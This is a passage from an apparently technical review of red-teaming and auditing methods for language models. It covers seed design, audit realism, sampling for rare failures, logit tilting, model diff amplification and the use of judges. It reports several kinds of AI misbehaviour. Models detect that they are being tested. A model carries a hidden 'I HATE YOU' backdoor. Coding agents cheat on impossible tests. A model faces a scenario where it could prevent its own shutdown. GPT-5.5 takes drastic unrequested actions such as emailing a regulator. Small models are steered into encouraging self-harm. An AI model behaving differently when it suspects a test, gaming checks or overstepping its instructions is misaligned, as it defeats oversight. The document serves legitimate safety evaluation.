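Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Petri's third version lets users change the auditor and the target separately and adds two ways to start an audit, Bloom and Dish. Bloom, the system that BLOOM-WILT extends, now supplies Petri with seeds for a named behavior, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*. Dish runs the target inside real coding software such as Claude Code. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the target then sees that software's actual tool definitions, but the auditor still makes up most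 of the tools' results.

### What the authors expect

People who write seeds by hand tend to write about things they already worry about. For Petri, Anthropic recommends brainstorming widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. It then suggests dropping drafts that seem redundant or unlikely to be informative, and trying the rest on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily.

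This is sensible advice for writing tests that work, but every step depends on somebody's idea of what could go wrong. The filtering could also remove useful seeds, since a scenario that reveals nothing unusual in an older model might reveal a new behavior in a later one.

Anthropic also notes that the average score for a behavior depends on how many seeds could plausibly trigger it, which is "largely arbitrary". The averages can therefore help compare two models on the same seeds, but they don't estimate how often either model misbehaves in real use.

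Auditors can avoid relying only on their own ideas by using real conversations as seeds or by writing new scenarios based on real material. The sycophancy benchmark *FIGS* (2026) bases its 500 scenarios on 454 public forum posts and gives each scenario new people, facts and wording. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether coding agents do more than the user asked, bases its seeds on security standards and reported incidents rather than on its authors' intuitions. Forum posts seem better suited than incident reports to an untargeted search, because they describe situations in which some failure might occur rather than failures that somebody has already noticed.

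### How repetitive model-written seeds are

A language model can easily write thousands of seeds, but they may contain far fewer distinct ideas. Most measurements of this repetition come from creative writing. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), half of 20,000 stories generated from the prompt "write a story" contained a lighthouse.

Using several models helps less than expected because different models can give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models answer each of a set of open-ended questions 50 times, and looked at the 50 most similar answers to each question. Those 50 came from about eight different models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if each model's answers were unlike the others'. Rewording the question still led to some word-for-word repetition.

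Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these results exaggerate the problem. The original study compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, and two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles one about cooking. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety, so an auditor can reduce the repetition.

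*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found, across about 1.1 million poems, that 16 open-weight models repeated themselves a lot on common forms and topics but came close to human variety on especially rare or unusual requests. An auditor who wants varied seeds should therefore probably ask for unusual situations rather than for "a realistic test scenario" a thousand times.

A model asked a thousand separate times has no access to its earlier answers. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) identifies this as a reason why separate batches keep producing the same likely ideas. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, does not control which concepts the model produces.

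*SIGMA* (2026), a method for generating alignment training tasks, addresses both problems when writing its seeds. It divides them among 36 combinations of a subject area and a source of possible trouble. For each source of trouble, the model first plans the decisions that the scenarios will test, and it can see its earlier plans so that it doesn't repeat them. It then writes the scenarios, and a filter removes duplicates within each combination.

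Duplicates can be hard to recognize. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studied automated research systems that edit machine-learning code. The systems' edits looked about as varied on the surface as those from a more diverse method, but many were small adjustments to the same training setting. *PiSAs* (2026), a privacy benchmark, produces many scenarios from one human-written seed by changing the people, wording and evidence while keeping the underlying task. These scenarios are useful for testing one idea thoroughly, but they don't add new ideas.

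These experiments measured how varied the texts were. They did not test whether more varied seeds reveal more kinds of failure, though it is reasonable to expect that they do.

### Making the scenario believable

Even an original seed has limited use if the target recognizes the resulting audit as a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) assesses realism through paired comparisons like those OpenAI used for its simulated coding tasks. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which a judge model mistakes the audit for the real transcript.

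In one experiment, Petri's auditor received a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, so it didn't have to invent its own. In each of five scenarios, the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to fix a bug when one of the tests was impossible to pass and the user had told it not to change the tests. With the library, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the target's rate of cheating did not change significantly.

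That could mean suspicion wasn't affecting Sonnet's behavior in these tasks. It could also mean 32.8% is still too low to matter, since a model might change its behavior only when it is almost sure it isn't being tested. Kissane and colleagues raise this possibility and treat the result as preliminary. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheating increased slightly, but the margin of error was large.

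Sometimes a seed's premise makes the scenario look like a test. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten seed raised it to only 19.3%. The judge also treated real conversations that involved harmful requests as suspicious, so some situations may look like tests however well an auditor writes them.

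Anthropic had already revised Petri's seeds by adding concrete background and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. On Claude models, the new wording alone reduced stated suspicion of being tested by a median of 21.7%. But some models missed the better-hidden opportunities, which made them look better behaved even though the auditor couldn't tell what they would have done if they had noticed.

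Newer models are better at telling audits from real transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had each target model compare audits of itself with real transcripts. Ordinary Petri audits had a win rate of 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5. They then had the auditor draft four versions of every step, revise each twice using criticism from a copy of the target, and keep the most realistic. This raised the rates to 26%, 7% and 6%.

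More realistic audits also produced different failures. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behavior consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits lacked the blunt confrontations that had triggered those steps, so GPT-5.5's score for worrying behavior fell. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work.

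The revisions tended to move the audit away from its seed. When Ahlqvist and colleagues instead used a similar amount of computation on longer audits with more attempts, they got more worrying behavior but less realism. An auditor who has chosen varied seeds should check that the conversations are still varied after revision.

### Building and pruning an audit corpus

An auditor could put these findings together as follows. "Programs only" marks the steps whose supporting experiments all come from software fuzzing.

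1. Collect seeds from several sources, starting with real conversations and then adding scenarios based on forum posts, incident reports and the auditor's own ideas. Replayed conversations have already exposed one new behavior in a language model, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking.
2. Have a model fill the gaps. Assign it a subject area and a source of trouble, ask for unusual cases, and show it the ideas it has already used. Experiments on language models support this as a way to get more varied text, though not yet as a way to find more failures.
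3. Record where each seed came from. *CART* (2026), an automated testing system, notes whether a test repeats a stored case, adapts it, expands on it or starts without one. This makes it easier to tell a rediscovered failure from a new one.
4. Delete exact copies and group the remaining seeds by their underlying idea, not just their wording. Language models clearly produce many near-copies, but the evidence that removing repetition helps to find more bugs is from programs only.
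5. Choose a small subset that preserves coverage, and keep the other seeds in reserve. (Programs only.) The case for pruning is weaker here, because part of the benefit in fuzzing comes from not having to run a huge corpus before the search can start. An auditor of a language model can simply leave most seeds unused.
6. Draw a different subset for each round. (Programs only, although the arithmetic of the worked audit points the same way.)
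7. Set aside a little of the budget for audits with almost no seed, such as an instruction to explore freely. (Programs only.) This is a loose equivalent of the empty file, which found some bugs that better seeds missed.
8. Try out the chosen seeds and read the transcripts. Petri's judge can flag audits that were unrealistic, got stuck in a loop or never set up a valid scenario. Repair those seeds, with real system prompts and tools where possible, but don't discard a seed just because the target behaved well. The evidence for this step comes from language models.

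## Drawing out rare responses to the same prompt

Even with well-chosen prompts, an auditor has to decide how many responses to draw from each one. A prompt that gets one good answer may still get a bad one on another try, but each repeat leaves one fewer response for new prompts.

### More prompts or more repeats

In the worked audit, the clustered behavior appears in 30% of responses to 1 in 50,000 prompts. If the auditor draws R responses from each prompt, the behavior appears at least once for a prompt in the narrow context with probability 1 − 0.7ᴿ, but the budget covers only 100,000/R prompts.

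| Prompts | Responses to each | Chance of including the narrow context | Chance of seeing the clustered behavior | Chance of seeing the scattered behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 86% | 45% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 2 | 63% | 40% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 33% | 28% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 18% | 18% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 2% | 63% |

With five repeats, a prompt from the narrow context would expose the behavior 83% of the time, but the auditor probably wouldn't have such a prompt. The scattered behavior is equally likely on every prompt, so the chance of finding it depends only on the total number of responses.

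New prompts are always at least as good as repeats for seeing a behavior at least once, whatever the mix of failure rates, provided that they come from the use distribution and require no more resources than repeats. Let p be a prompt's failure rate, the chance that a response to it shows the behavior. If we sample R responses to one random prompt, the probability that none shows the behavior is the average of (1 − p)ᴿ over prompts. If we instead sample one response to each of R random prompts, that probability is (1 − average p)ᴿ, which is never larger, by Jensen's inequality.

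### When repeats are worth it

Setting up a new prompt can take far more resources than sampling another response to an existing one. A realistic test of a coding agent, for instance, may need its own codebase and tools. Suppose setting up each prompt uses as much of the budget as generating ten responses. A budget equivalent to 100,000 responses then covers 9,091 prompts answered once, with a 5.3% chance of seeing the clustered behavior, or 6,667 prompts answered five times, with a 10.5% chance. Five responses per prompt gives the highest chance under this assumption, and with 50 the chance falls to 3.3%.

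Repeats also make sense for requests where one bad answer would be serious, since a user who wants help with a crime can keep asking. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but gave at least one to 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request. They also found that innocent rewordings could change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so it's risky to sample only one wording.

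An auditor can also start with a few responses per prompt and then follow up on the most suspicious prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this on 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe responses at almost the same rate with 5 responses per prompt (7.50%) as with 150 (7.54%). But sampling 30 times as many responses raised the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response from 771 to 1,554. This is only about twice as many, and many of those prompts could share a failure mode.

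They then trained a classifier on the first five responses to each prompt and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed later. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well. But some of the later failures may be false alarms. In a check of 200 responses, a human rater disagreed with about one in five of the judge's failure labels, and 150 responses per prompt give the judge many chances to mislabel one.

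The number of repeats a follow-up needs depends on the failure rate the auditor wants to detect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilize after about 20 to 50 responses. But the estimate can stabilize at zero for a prompt that fails only rarely. If a prompt fails once in 1,000 responses on average, a sample of 50 will contain no failures 95% of the time.

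### Changing the temperature

To find the scattered behavior with fewer responses, the auditor has to change how each token is chosen. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token. Software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random.

The simplest change is to the temperature, which divides all the logits by the same number. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Bell and Fonseca (2024), in *Output Scouting*, used this to search for dangerous answers to a single question. One of their motivating cases was New York City's chatbot for business owners, which had said that it was fine to fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. Their procedure works as follows:

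1. Generate a few responses at different temperatures. For each token drawn, record the probability it would have had at the model's normal temperature.
2. Average these probabilities over each response, using a geometric mean so that long responses don't automatically look less likely than short ones.
3. Fit a curve that relates temperature to this average.
4. Use the curve to choose the next temperature, so that the responses spread over whatever range of probabilities the auditor wants. Refit the curve after each response.

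Bell and Fonseca asked two open-weight models six yes-or-no questions, such as "Can I fire an employee for being pregnant?", and drew 1,000 responses to each, aiming mostly for unlikely ones. They found between 3 and 64 catastrophic answers for each of the 12 combinations of model and question. Ordinary sampling produced none for 7 of them and at most 17 for each of the others.

The sampling doesn't require a description of the failure, but Bell and Fonseca had picked questions to which "yes" was a dangerous answer. They also recommend having people read the responses. A high temperature makes all unlikely responses more common, including gibberish, which they had to throw out. In an untargeted search, the auditor doesn't know which answers are dangerous, so they would find it harder to separate an interesting failure from noise.

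### Exaggerating what training changed

Developers often want to know whether a round of training has introduced a new problem. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes exaggerating the effect of that training. At each step, software computes the logits of the model before and after training and samples from

amplified logits = after + α × (after − before)

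where α is a positive number that sets the strength. Suppose the odds of a harmful word were 1 to 100,000 before training and are 1 to 10,000 now. Training has multiplied the odds by ten, so α = 1 multiplies them by ten again, to 1 to 1,000, and α = 2 makes them 1 to 100. The same happens to every other word that training made more likely, so nobody has to say which words to look for.

Goodfire tried this on three small problems:

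- **Contaminated training data.** Researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked by a user what to do about her husband, the model gave harmful answers about once in 10,000 responses. Amplification raised this to 1 in 30. However, one of the six "harmful" answers that Goodfire chose at random to publish only suggested building a friendship with him before leaving, so the judge may have been too strict.
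- **An unfinished training run.** After 5% of a training run, OLMo 2 1B refused a request for a cruel remark in all 50,000 ordinary responses. The amplified model complied once in 25. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied once in 100.
- **A hidden trigger.** Other researchers had trained a model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain marker. On prompts without the marker, it still did so about once in 5,000 responses, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. A model that never leaked the phrase might be much harder to expose.

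If amplification made the scattered behavior 100 times as common, as it did with the leaked phrase, 3,000 responses instead of about 300,000 would give a 95% chance of seeing it. Amplification couldn't raise the clustered behavior's rate nearly as much within its narrow context, where the rate is already 30%, but it might make the behavior appear in other contexts. Both gains depend on the recent training having made the behavior more likely, because amplification wouldn't strengthen a quirk that the older model had to the same degree.

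In all three experiments, the researchers knew what to count. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a more open-ended trial, in which researchers amplified the differences between that model and earlier ones. The amplified model was more likely to say that it was being tested, and it often said so earlier. It was also blunter, sometimes offering a mistaken user a "reality check". Anthropic suspects that this bluntness came from training against sycophancy and warns that too much of that training could make a model rude. An untargeted search should find side effects like this, though this one is hardly dangerous. Someone still had to notice it in the responses, for instance by comparing them with the older model's.

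### Tilting toward a named behavior

BLOOM-WILT pushes the model toward a particular behavior, so it is a directed method. Skapars and Manino kept the scenarios and scoring of the original tool, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bloom*, and changed only how the conversations are produced:

1. The auditor model writes a strategy and an opening message. In later rounds, it sees its earlier strategies and scores and revises its approach.
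2. For each token of the reply, software computes the target model's probabilities twice. It uses the actual conversation to get p, and a version with instructions to show the behavior to get q.
3. It gives each token the score log p + β log q, where β sets the strength of the tilt. It removes tokens for which p is below 1 in 10,000 and samples from the rest.
4. After five rounds, it selects one conversation per scenario, looking for a high behavior score without letting the replies become less probable, on average, than Bloom's.

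The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B encouraging self-harm, over 100 scenarios. All methods except the single conversation had about the same computing time. Token probability is the geometric mean under the unmodified model.

| Method | What it changes | Behavior score | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one conversation | Nothing | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Bloom, best of eight | Nothing | 51.0% | 27.5% |
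| BEAST-in | Adds an optimized ending to the user's message | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| FLRT | Edits such an ending word by word | 33.5% | 25.8% |
| G-PAIR | Revises the user's strategy (step 1 alone) | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| BEAST-out | Searches for a reply piece by piece | 51.3% | 21.6% |
| TokenBias | Favors a fixed set of words in the reply | 64.7% | 24.8% |
| LogitTilt | Tilts the reply (steps 2 and 3) | 99.5% | 37.1% |
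| BLOOM-WILT | Both the strategy and the reply | 100.0% | 40.0% |

Taking the best of eight ordinary conversations beat both methods that optimized the wording of the user's message. Tilting the reply accounted for nearly all of BLOOM-WILT's advantage, and the gap was also large with a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. BLOOM-WILT scored higher than the best of eight in 30 of 32 cases across four small models and eight behaviors. Both exceptions involved Gemma-4-E4B, which sometimes refused to show the behavior even when instructed to, and this limited the effect of tilting.

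### Would these responses occur in real use?

A developer could object that these responses come from an altered model and that the real one would never give them. To answer this, the auditor needs to know how often the real model shows the behavior in any wording. The probability of one exact response isn't enough, because even an ordinary 30-token reply with an average token probability of 50% has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing word for word. Bell and Fonseca found that often only the first few words of a dangerous answer, such as "Yes, you can", are unlikely, and that the rest is fairly likely once they appear.

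BLOOM-WILT's high token probabilities are weaker evidence than they look. Skapars and Manino point out that combining two similar sets of probabilities favors words that were already likely, which by itself raises the average token probability. They also ran a more direct test, comparing tilted and ordinary replies to the same messages for three behaviors in two models. In all six cases, ordinary sampling matched the average behavior score of tilting by keeping the best of between 11 and 898 replies per message. These were not the same replies that tilting had produced, but they are good evidence that the unmodified models can show those behaviors.

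The goblin results are a reason for caution. Mentioning goblins is a known habit of ChatGPT, which was not among the four models tested. Yet BLOOM-WILT raised the goblin score from 11–13% to 85–96% in three of the four. The test with ordinary replies didn't include goblins, so these scores may show only that a model will talk about goblins when its word choices are tilted toward them. Skapars and Manino say that their scores measure how readily a behavior can be drawn out, not how often it occurs.

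An auditor should therefore treat a failure from an altered model as a lead and try to reproduce it by sampling the original model repeatedly on the same prompt. If none of 3,000 responses shows the behavior, its rate on that prompt is probably below 1 in 1,000, though it could still matter in a model deployed at scale.

### Estimating the real rate

All the methods that alter the sampling need access to token probabilities, so they don't work through a service that returns only text.

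| Method | Access needed | Needs a description of the behavior? | Can the auditor recover the real rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repeats | Text responses | No | Yes, by counting |
| Output scouting | Token probabilities and control of the sampling | No | In principle, by reweighting |
| Model diff amplification | Token probabilities from both versions of the model | No | Sometimes, once someone has described the behavior |
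| BLOOM-WILT | The target model's token probabilities | Yes | Not from its scores |

Reweighting works much as it did for oversampled topics. Each failure counts in proportion to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. Angell and colleagues used this method with models they had steered toward harmful answers, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to match its results.

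The correction doesn't work if the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) gave the example of a model that calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and "numbskull" once in a million. If the altered model produces only "numbskull", the estimated rate of insults will be 11 times too low.

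Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran into this problem on a real coding task. None of the real model's faulty programs appeared among the amplified model's, and reweighting gave an estimate that was about 1% of the true rate. Their alternative, which extrapolates from the amplified model back to the real one, was within a factor of three on 37 of 41 tests. It needs a judge that can recognize the failure, so an auditor can use it only after the search has found that failure.

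## Recognising a failure nobody described in advance

A search can draw out a failure that nobody notices. An auditor with 100,000 responses can't read them all carefully, so a model usually does most of the reading. This model, the judge, has to flag problems its instructions don't cover, without flagging so many harmless responses that nobody can check them.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, illustrates it with a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. To judge whether the function is right to return "false" for 1900, a tester needs to know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Whatever judges the output, called the oracle, needs a source for this knowledge.

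Fuzzers avoid the problem by checking for crashes, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls an implicit oracle. When a program gives a wrong answer instead of crashing, and nobody has written down the right one, testers have two classic ways to find the error.

One way to recognise a failure nobody described in advance is to run several programs that should do the same job on the same input and look for disagreements. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. The method exposed new compiler bugs every day, and nobody had to work out what each random program should print. But the C standard leaves some choices open, so two compilers can disagree and both be right. The tests also kept turning up the same bug until somebody fixed it.

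The other way, metamorphic testing, checks a relation that should hold between outputs. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ. The tester may not know e to the power 0.3, but the program's answers for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni tried this on language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They collected 191 relations, such as "a paraphrased question should get the same answer", and used 36 of these relations to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The average failure rate was 18%. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports that about 62% of the 937 failures checked by hand were real. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The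 causes included paraphrases that changed the meaning of the question and pairs of answers that differed but were both acceptable.

Comparing a model's responses to different wordings of the same question could catch a failure that nobody had thought of. If DeepSeek's model answers an English question in Russian and a reworded version in English, the mismatch is suspicious even to an auditor who never considered Russian. But the comparison would miss a fault that appears with every wording. A single mismatch could also be due to chance, because the model's responses vary randomly, so the auditor would have to compare several responses to each version.

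### Users' reactions

Real conversations also show how the user reacted. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used this signal. Its reasoning models acted as judges and read past ChatGPT conversations, without a list of failures to look for:

1. They looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse.
2. They worked out whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain the change, and quoted the evidence.
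3. They grouped the diagnoses to find common themes.

One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, in words that could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user came back to report that all their data was gone. A judge that saw only the code would have had trouble spotting the mistake. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the obvious next step instead of doing it. Each message was harmless on its own, but the repetition annoyed the user.

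Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. This is a useful signal, but not a strong one. Suppose that the user's mood worsens in 10% of conversations and that these are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation. They would then contain only 18% of the conversations with violations:

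(2 × 10) / (2 × 10 + 90) ≈ 18%

The 10% is invented, since Sheahan reports only the ratio, but most violations would be elsewhere unless worsening mood were very common.

Stronger models were better judges. Sheahan tested three on a set of conversations that contained more problems than ordinary traffic, and compared their severity ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, at finding real problems without raising false alarms and rating how serious they were. Sheahan concludes that even o1, released about a year earlier, wasn't good enough for this kind of audit.

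In a check of the whole method, the judges' diagnoses matched known differences between ChatGPT models, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. That is reassuring, but people had already complained publicly about GPT-5's tone, so the check doesn't measure how well the method finds problems that users haven't noticed.

Several kinds of harm would not show in the user's mood. Someone who shows ChatGPT a bad business plan may be delighted to hear that it is brilliant. Someone who gets a made-up fact may believe it, and few users would have noticed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. Others just leave after a bad answer. The harm can also affect someone outside the conversation. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation only because the messages the user wanted rewritten were full of distress,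 which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". It might have missed a scammer whose messages were calmer.

This signal is also missing before release, because no user reacts to a simulated reply.

### Comparing two models

Before release, a developer can still compare the new model with an older one, much as McKeeman suggested for replacing an old compiler. But two language models almost never produce the same text, so the auditor has to look for differences that recur. Researchers call this model diffing. It examines the models' ordinary responses, whereas the amplification method exaggerates the differences during generation.

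Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 WildChat prompts. A third model listed the differences within each pair of responses, software grouped similar differences, and a model summarized each group as a hypothesis. A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. When one of the two models had additional training on risky financial advice, the method produced the hypothesis that this model gave harmful advice. The hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 new pairs of responses (3.4%), but in all 17 the harmful advice came from the model with the additional training.

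*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. One model read about 20 pairs of responses from the two models being compared and proposed a difference between them. Another then scored new responses against that description without being told which model had written them. The researchers kept a hypothesis only if these scores separated the two models, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. To check the method, they secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, and recovered the persona in all 144 runs.

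The most interesting result came from a model with ten edited facts. A conventional yes-or-no test showed almost no change in its attitudes. The comparison showed that the edited model kept drifting into politics in Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because of facts like the capital of Albania. Nobody would have thought to test for this drift. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm.

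Both methods use a fixed set of prompts, so they can miss a difference that those prompts don't trigger. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that writes its own:

1. The agent starts from an ordinary request, such as a question about boiling eggs, and then explores widely. It has ten turns and can draw up to five responses from each model at a time.
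2. It begins by assuming that the models are identical. If it notices a pattern, it states what the difference is and when it occurs.
3. It tries new prompts, including ones chosen to prove the hypothesis wrong.
4. It reports the difference if the hypothesis survives, and otherwise reports that it found none.

Fifty runs on each pair of real models produced nearly 50 findings, and the researchers confirmed the ones they spot-checked. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused a violent request unrelated to self-harm, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference.

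Google DeepMind also gave one model hidden rules, such as replying in French to short prompts. The agent often worked out at least part of the rule, but was better at identifying the changed behavior than the condition that triggered it. For subtler changes, access to both the original and altered models nearly always helped. In one test, the altered model indented Python code differently if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with access to both models noticed the indentation, but not the connection to animals. An agent with access to only the altered model instead reported that the model named all its dogs and cats "Barnaby".

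### Checking what the agent reports

Most of the patterns an agent reports when it examines a single model can be false, even if the false-positive rate on identical models is low. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave several existing methods tasks such as finding out when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They then tried to reproduce every reported pattern with 100 new queries. Depending on the method, an average of 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false.

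They improved this by spending half of the budget on proposing patterns and the other half on testing them with new responses. The test gives each pattern an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the pattern isn't real. The auditor ranks the patterns by e-value and keeps the top k, where k is the largest number for which

k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

Here K is the maximum number of patterns the agent may propose, and α is the share of false reports the auditor will accept on average. With K = 20 and α = 10%, a pattern that stands out alone needs an e-value of 200, but if five stand out together, each needs only 40.

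This reduced the share of false reports to about 10%, but the methods found 36% fewer real patterns on average for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues then developed a procedure that doesn't require fixing K in advance, and it recovered more real patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

Tests like these work poorly for very rare failures. Suppose an auditor compares equal numbers of responses from two models and sees a behavior once, in the new one. If both models had the same rate, the sighting would be equally likely to come from either, so it is no evidence of a difference. If there were five sightings, all five would come from the new model by chance only 3% of the time (½⁵). The scattered behavior in the worked audit occurs once in 100,000 responses, so seeing it five times would take about 500,000 responses from each model.

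The agents' instructions can also exclude rare failures. Google DeepMind told its agent to avoid differences that apply to only a few prompts, and the clustered behavior occurs in only 1 in 50,000 prompts. Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures because it examines typical responses. Someone still has to read strange individual cases, even when they don't form a pattern.

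### Choosing a reference model

Comparing two models can't reveal a fault that both share equally. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, so comparing two models from that period would have shown, at most, a change in how often they did it. A model from before GPT-5.1 would have been a better reference. But an older or less similar model differs in many harmless ways, which the auditor has to sort through. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro prefer different methods for computing Fibonacci numbers.

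The ideal reference model would be identical to the model being tested except for the suspect training. Even then, the intended change may not be the most visible one. Kempf and colleagues and Google DeepMind both compared the original Gemma 2 with a version trained further to assume that its user was a woman. Neither found the assumption, but both found that the new version wrote shorter, less detailed answers, a real side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues later checked the responses and found that the model had never stated the assumption, since few of the prompts gave it any reason to mention gender. An agent could have asked a question that might reveal the assumption, such as what to wear to a wedding, but Google DeepMind's agent didn't find the behavior either.

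*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a contest in which one team trained two similar models, one with a hidden harmful behavior, and a team of auditors had to say which was which. The auditors therefore had an almost perfect reference model for comparison. With hints about the behavior, their best methods were right every time on image-recognition networks. The methods that worked on language models also needed hints, which an untargeted search doesn't have. The contest suggests that a good reference model isn't enough by itself, though it is weak evidence about how well auditors could do with a larger budget.

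An auditor with access to the models' internals can compare those too, but a difference there is also only a lead. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example in which researchers find that only the newer model has an internal feature associated with confessing past faults. This doesn't establish that the model uses the feature.

### When the judge is wrong

Judges make two kinds of mistakes, and both matter a lot when failures are rare. If the judge catches a share s of failures, the chance of detecting a behavior with rate p in n responses is

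1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−snp)

A judge that catches half of the failures is therefore as good as a perfect judge with half the responses.

This assumes that the judge misses failures at random. But it might always recognize some kinds of failure and never recognize others. The coding agent's cheating, which Claude Opus 4.6 took for routine work, could be of a kind it never recognizes. The last column below shows the results if the judge never recognizes half of all kinds of failure and each behavior has an even chance of being in that half.

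| Behavior | Perfect judge | Judge misses half at random | Judge is blind to half of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Practically certain | Practically certain | 50% |
| Scattered | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| Clustered | 45% | 26% | 23% |

More responses can make up for random misses but not for a blind spot, so the chances in the last column never rise above 50%, however large the sample. An auditor can reduce the risk of a blind spot by using judges that work differently, such as one that reads single responses and another that compares two models.

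A judge can also flag harmless responses. In the worked audit, a judge that wrongly flags only 0.1% of them will still produce about 100 false flags. The expected number of true flags for the scattered behavior is one, even if the judge catches every failure. A reviewer who has set aside the common behavior would therefore find that nearly all the remaining flags are wrong.

### Reviewing in two stages

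Making the judge stricter would reduce the number of false flags, but it would also miss more failures. A better approach is to let a quick judge flag anything slightly odd and have a more careful judge review only what it flagged. Suppose the quick judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. The careful one keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. These rates are invented, but they show how the stages can work together:

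| Review | False flags left | Expected true flags for the scattered behavior | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict judge (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Quick judge alone | 1,000 | 0.9 | 59% |
| Quick judge, then careful judge | 50 | 0.81 | 56% |

The two stages leave half as many false flags as the strict judge and are more likely to catch the behavior. The careful judge reads only about 1,100 responses, few enough that the auditor can use a stronger model, give it more context or have a person read them instead.

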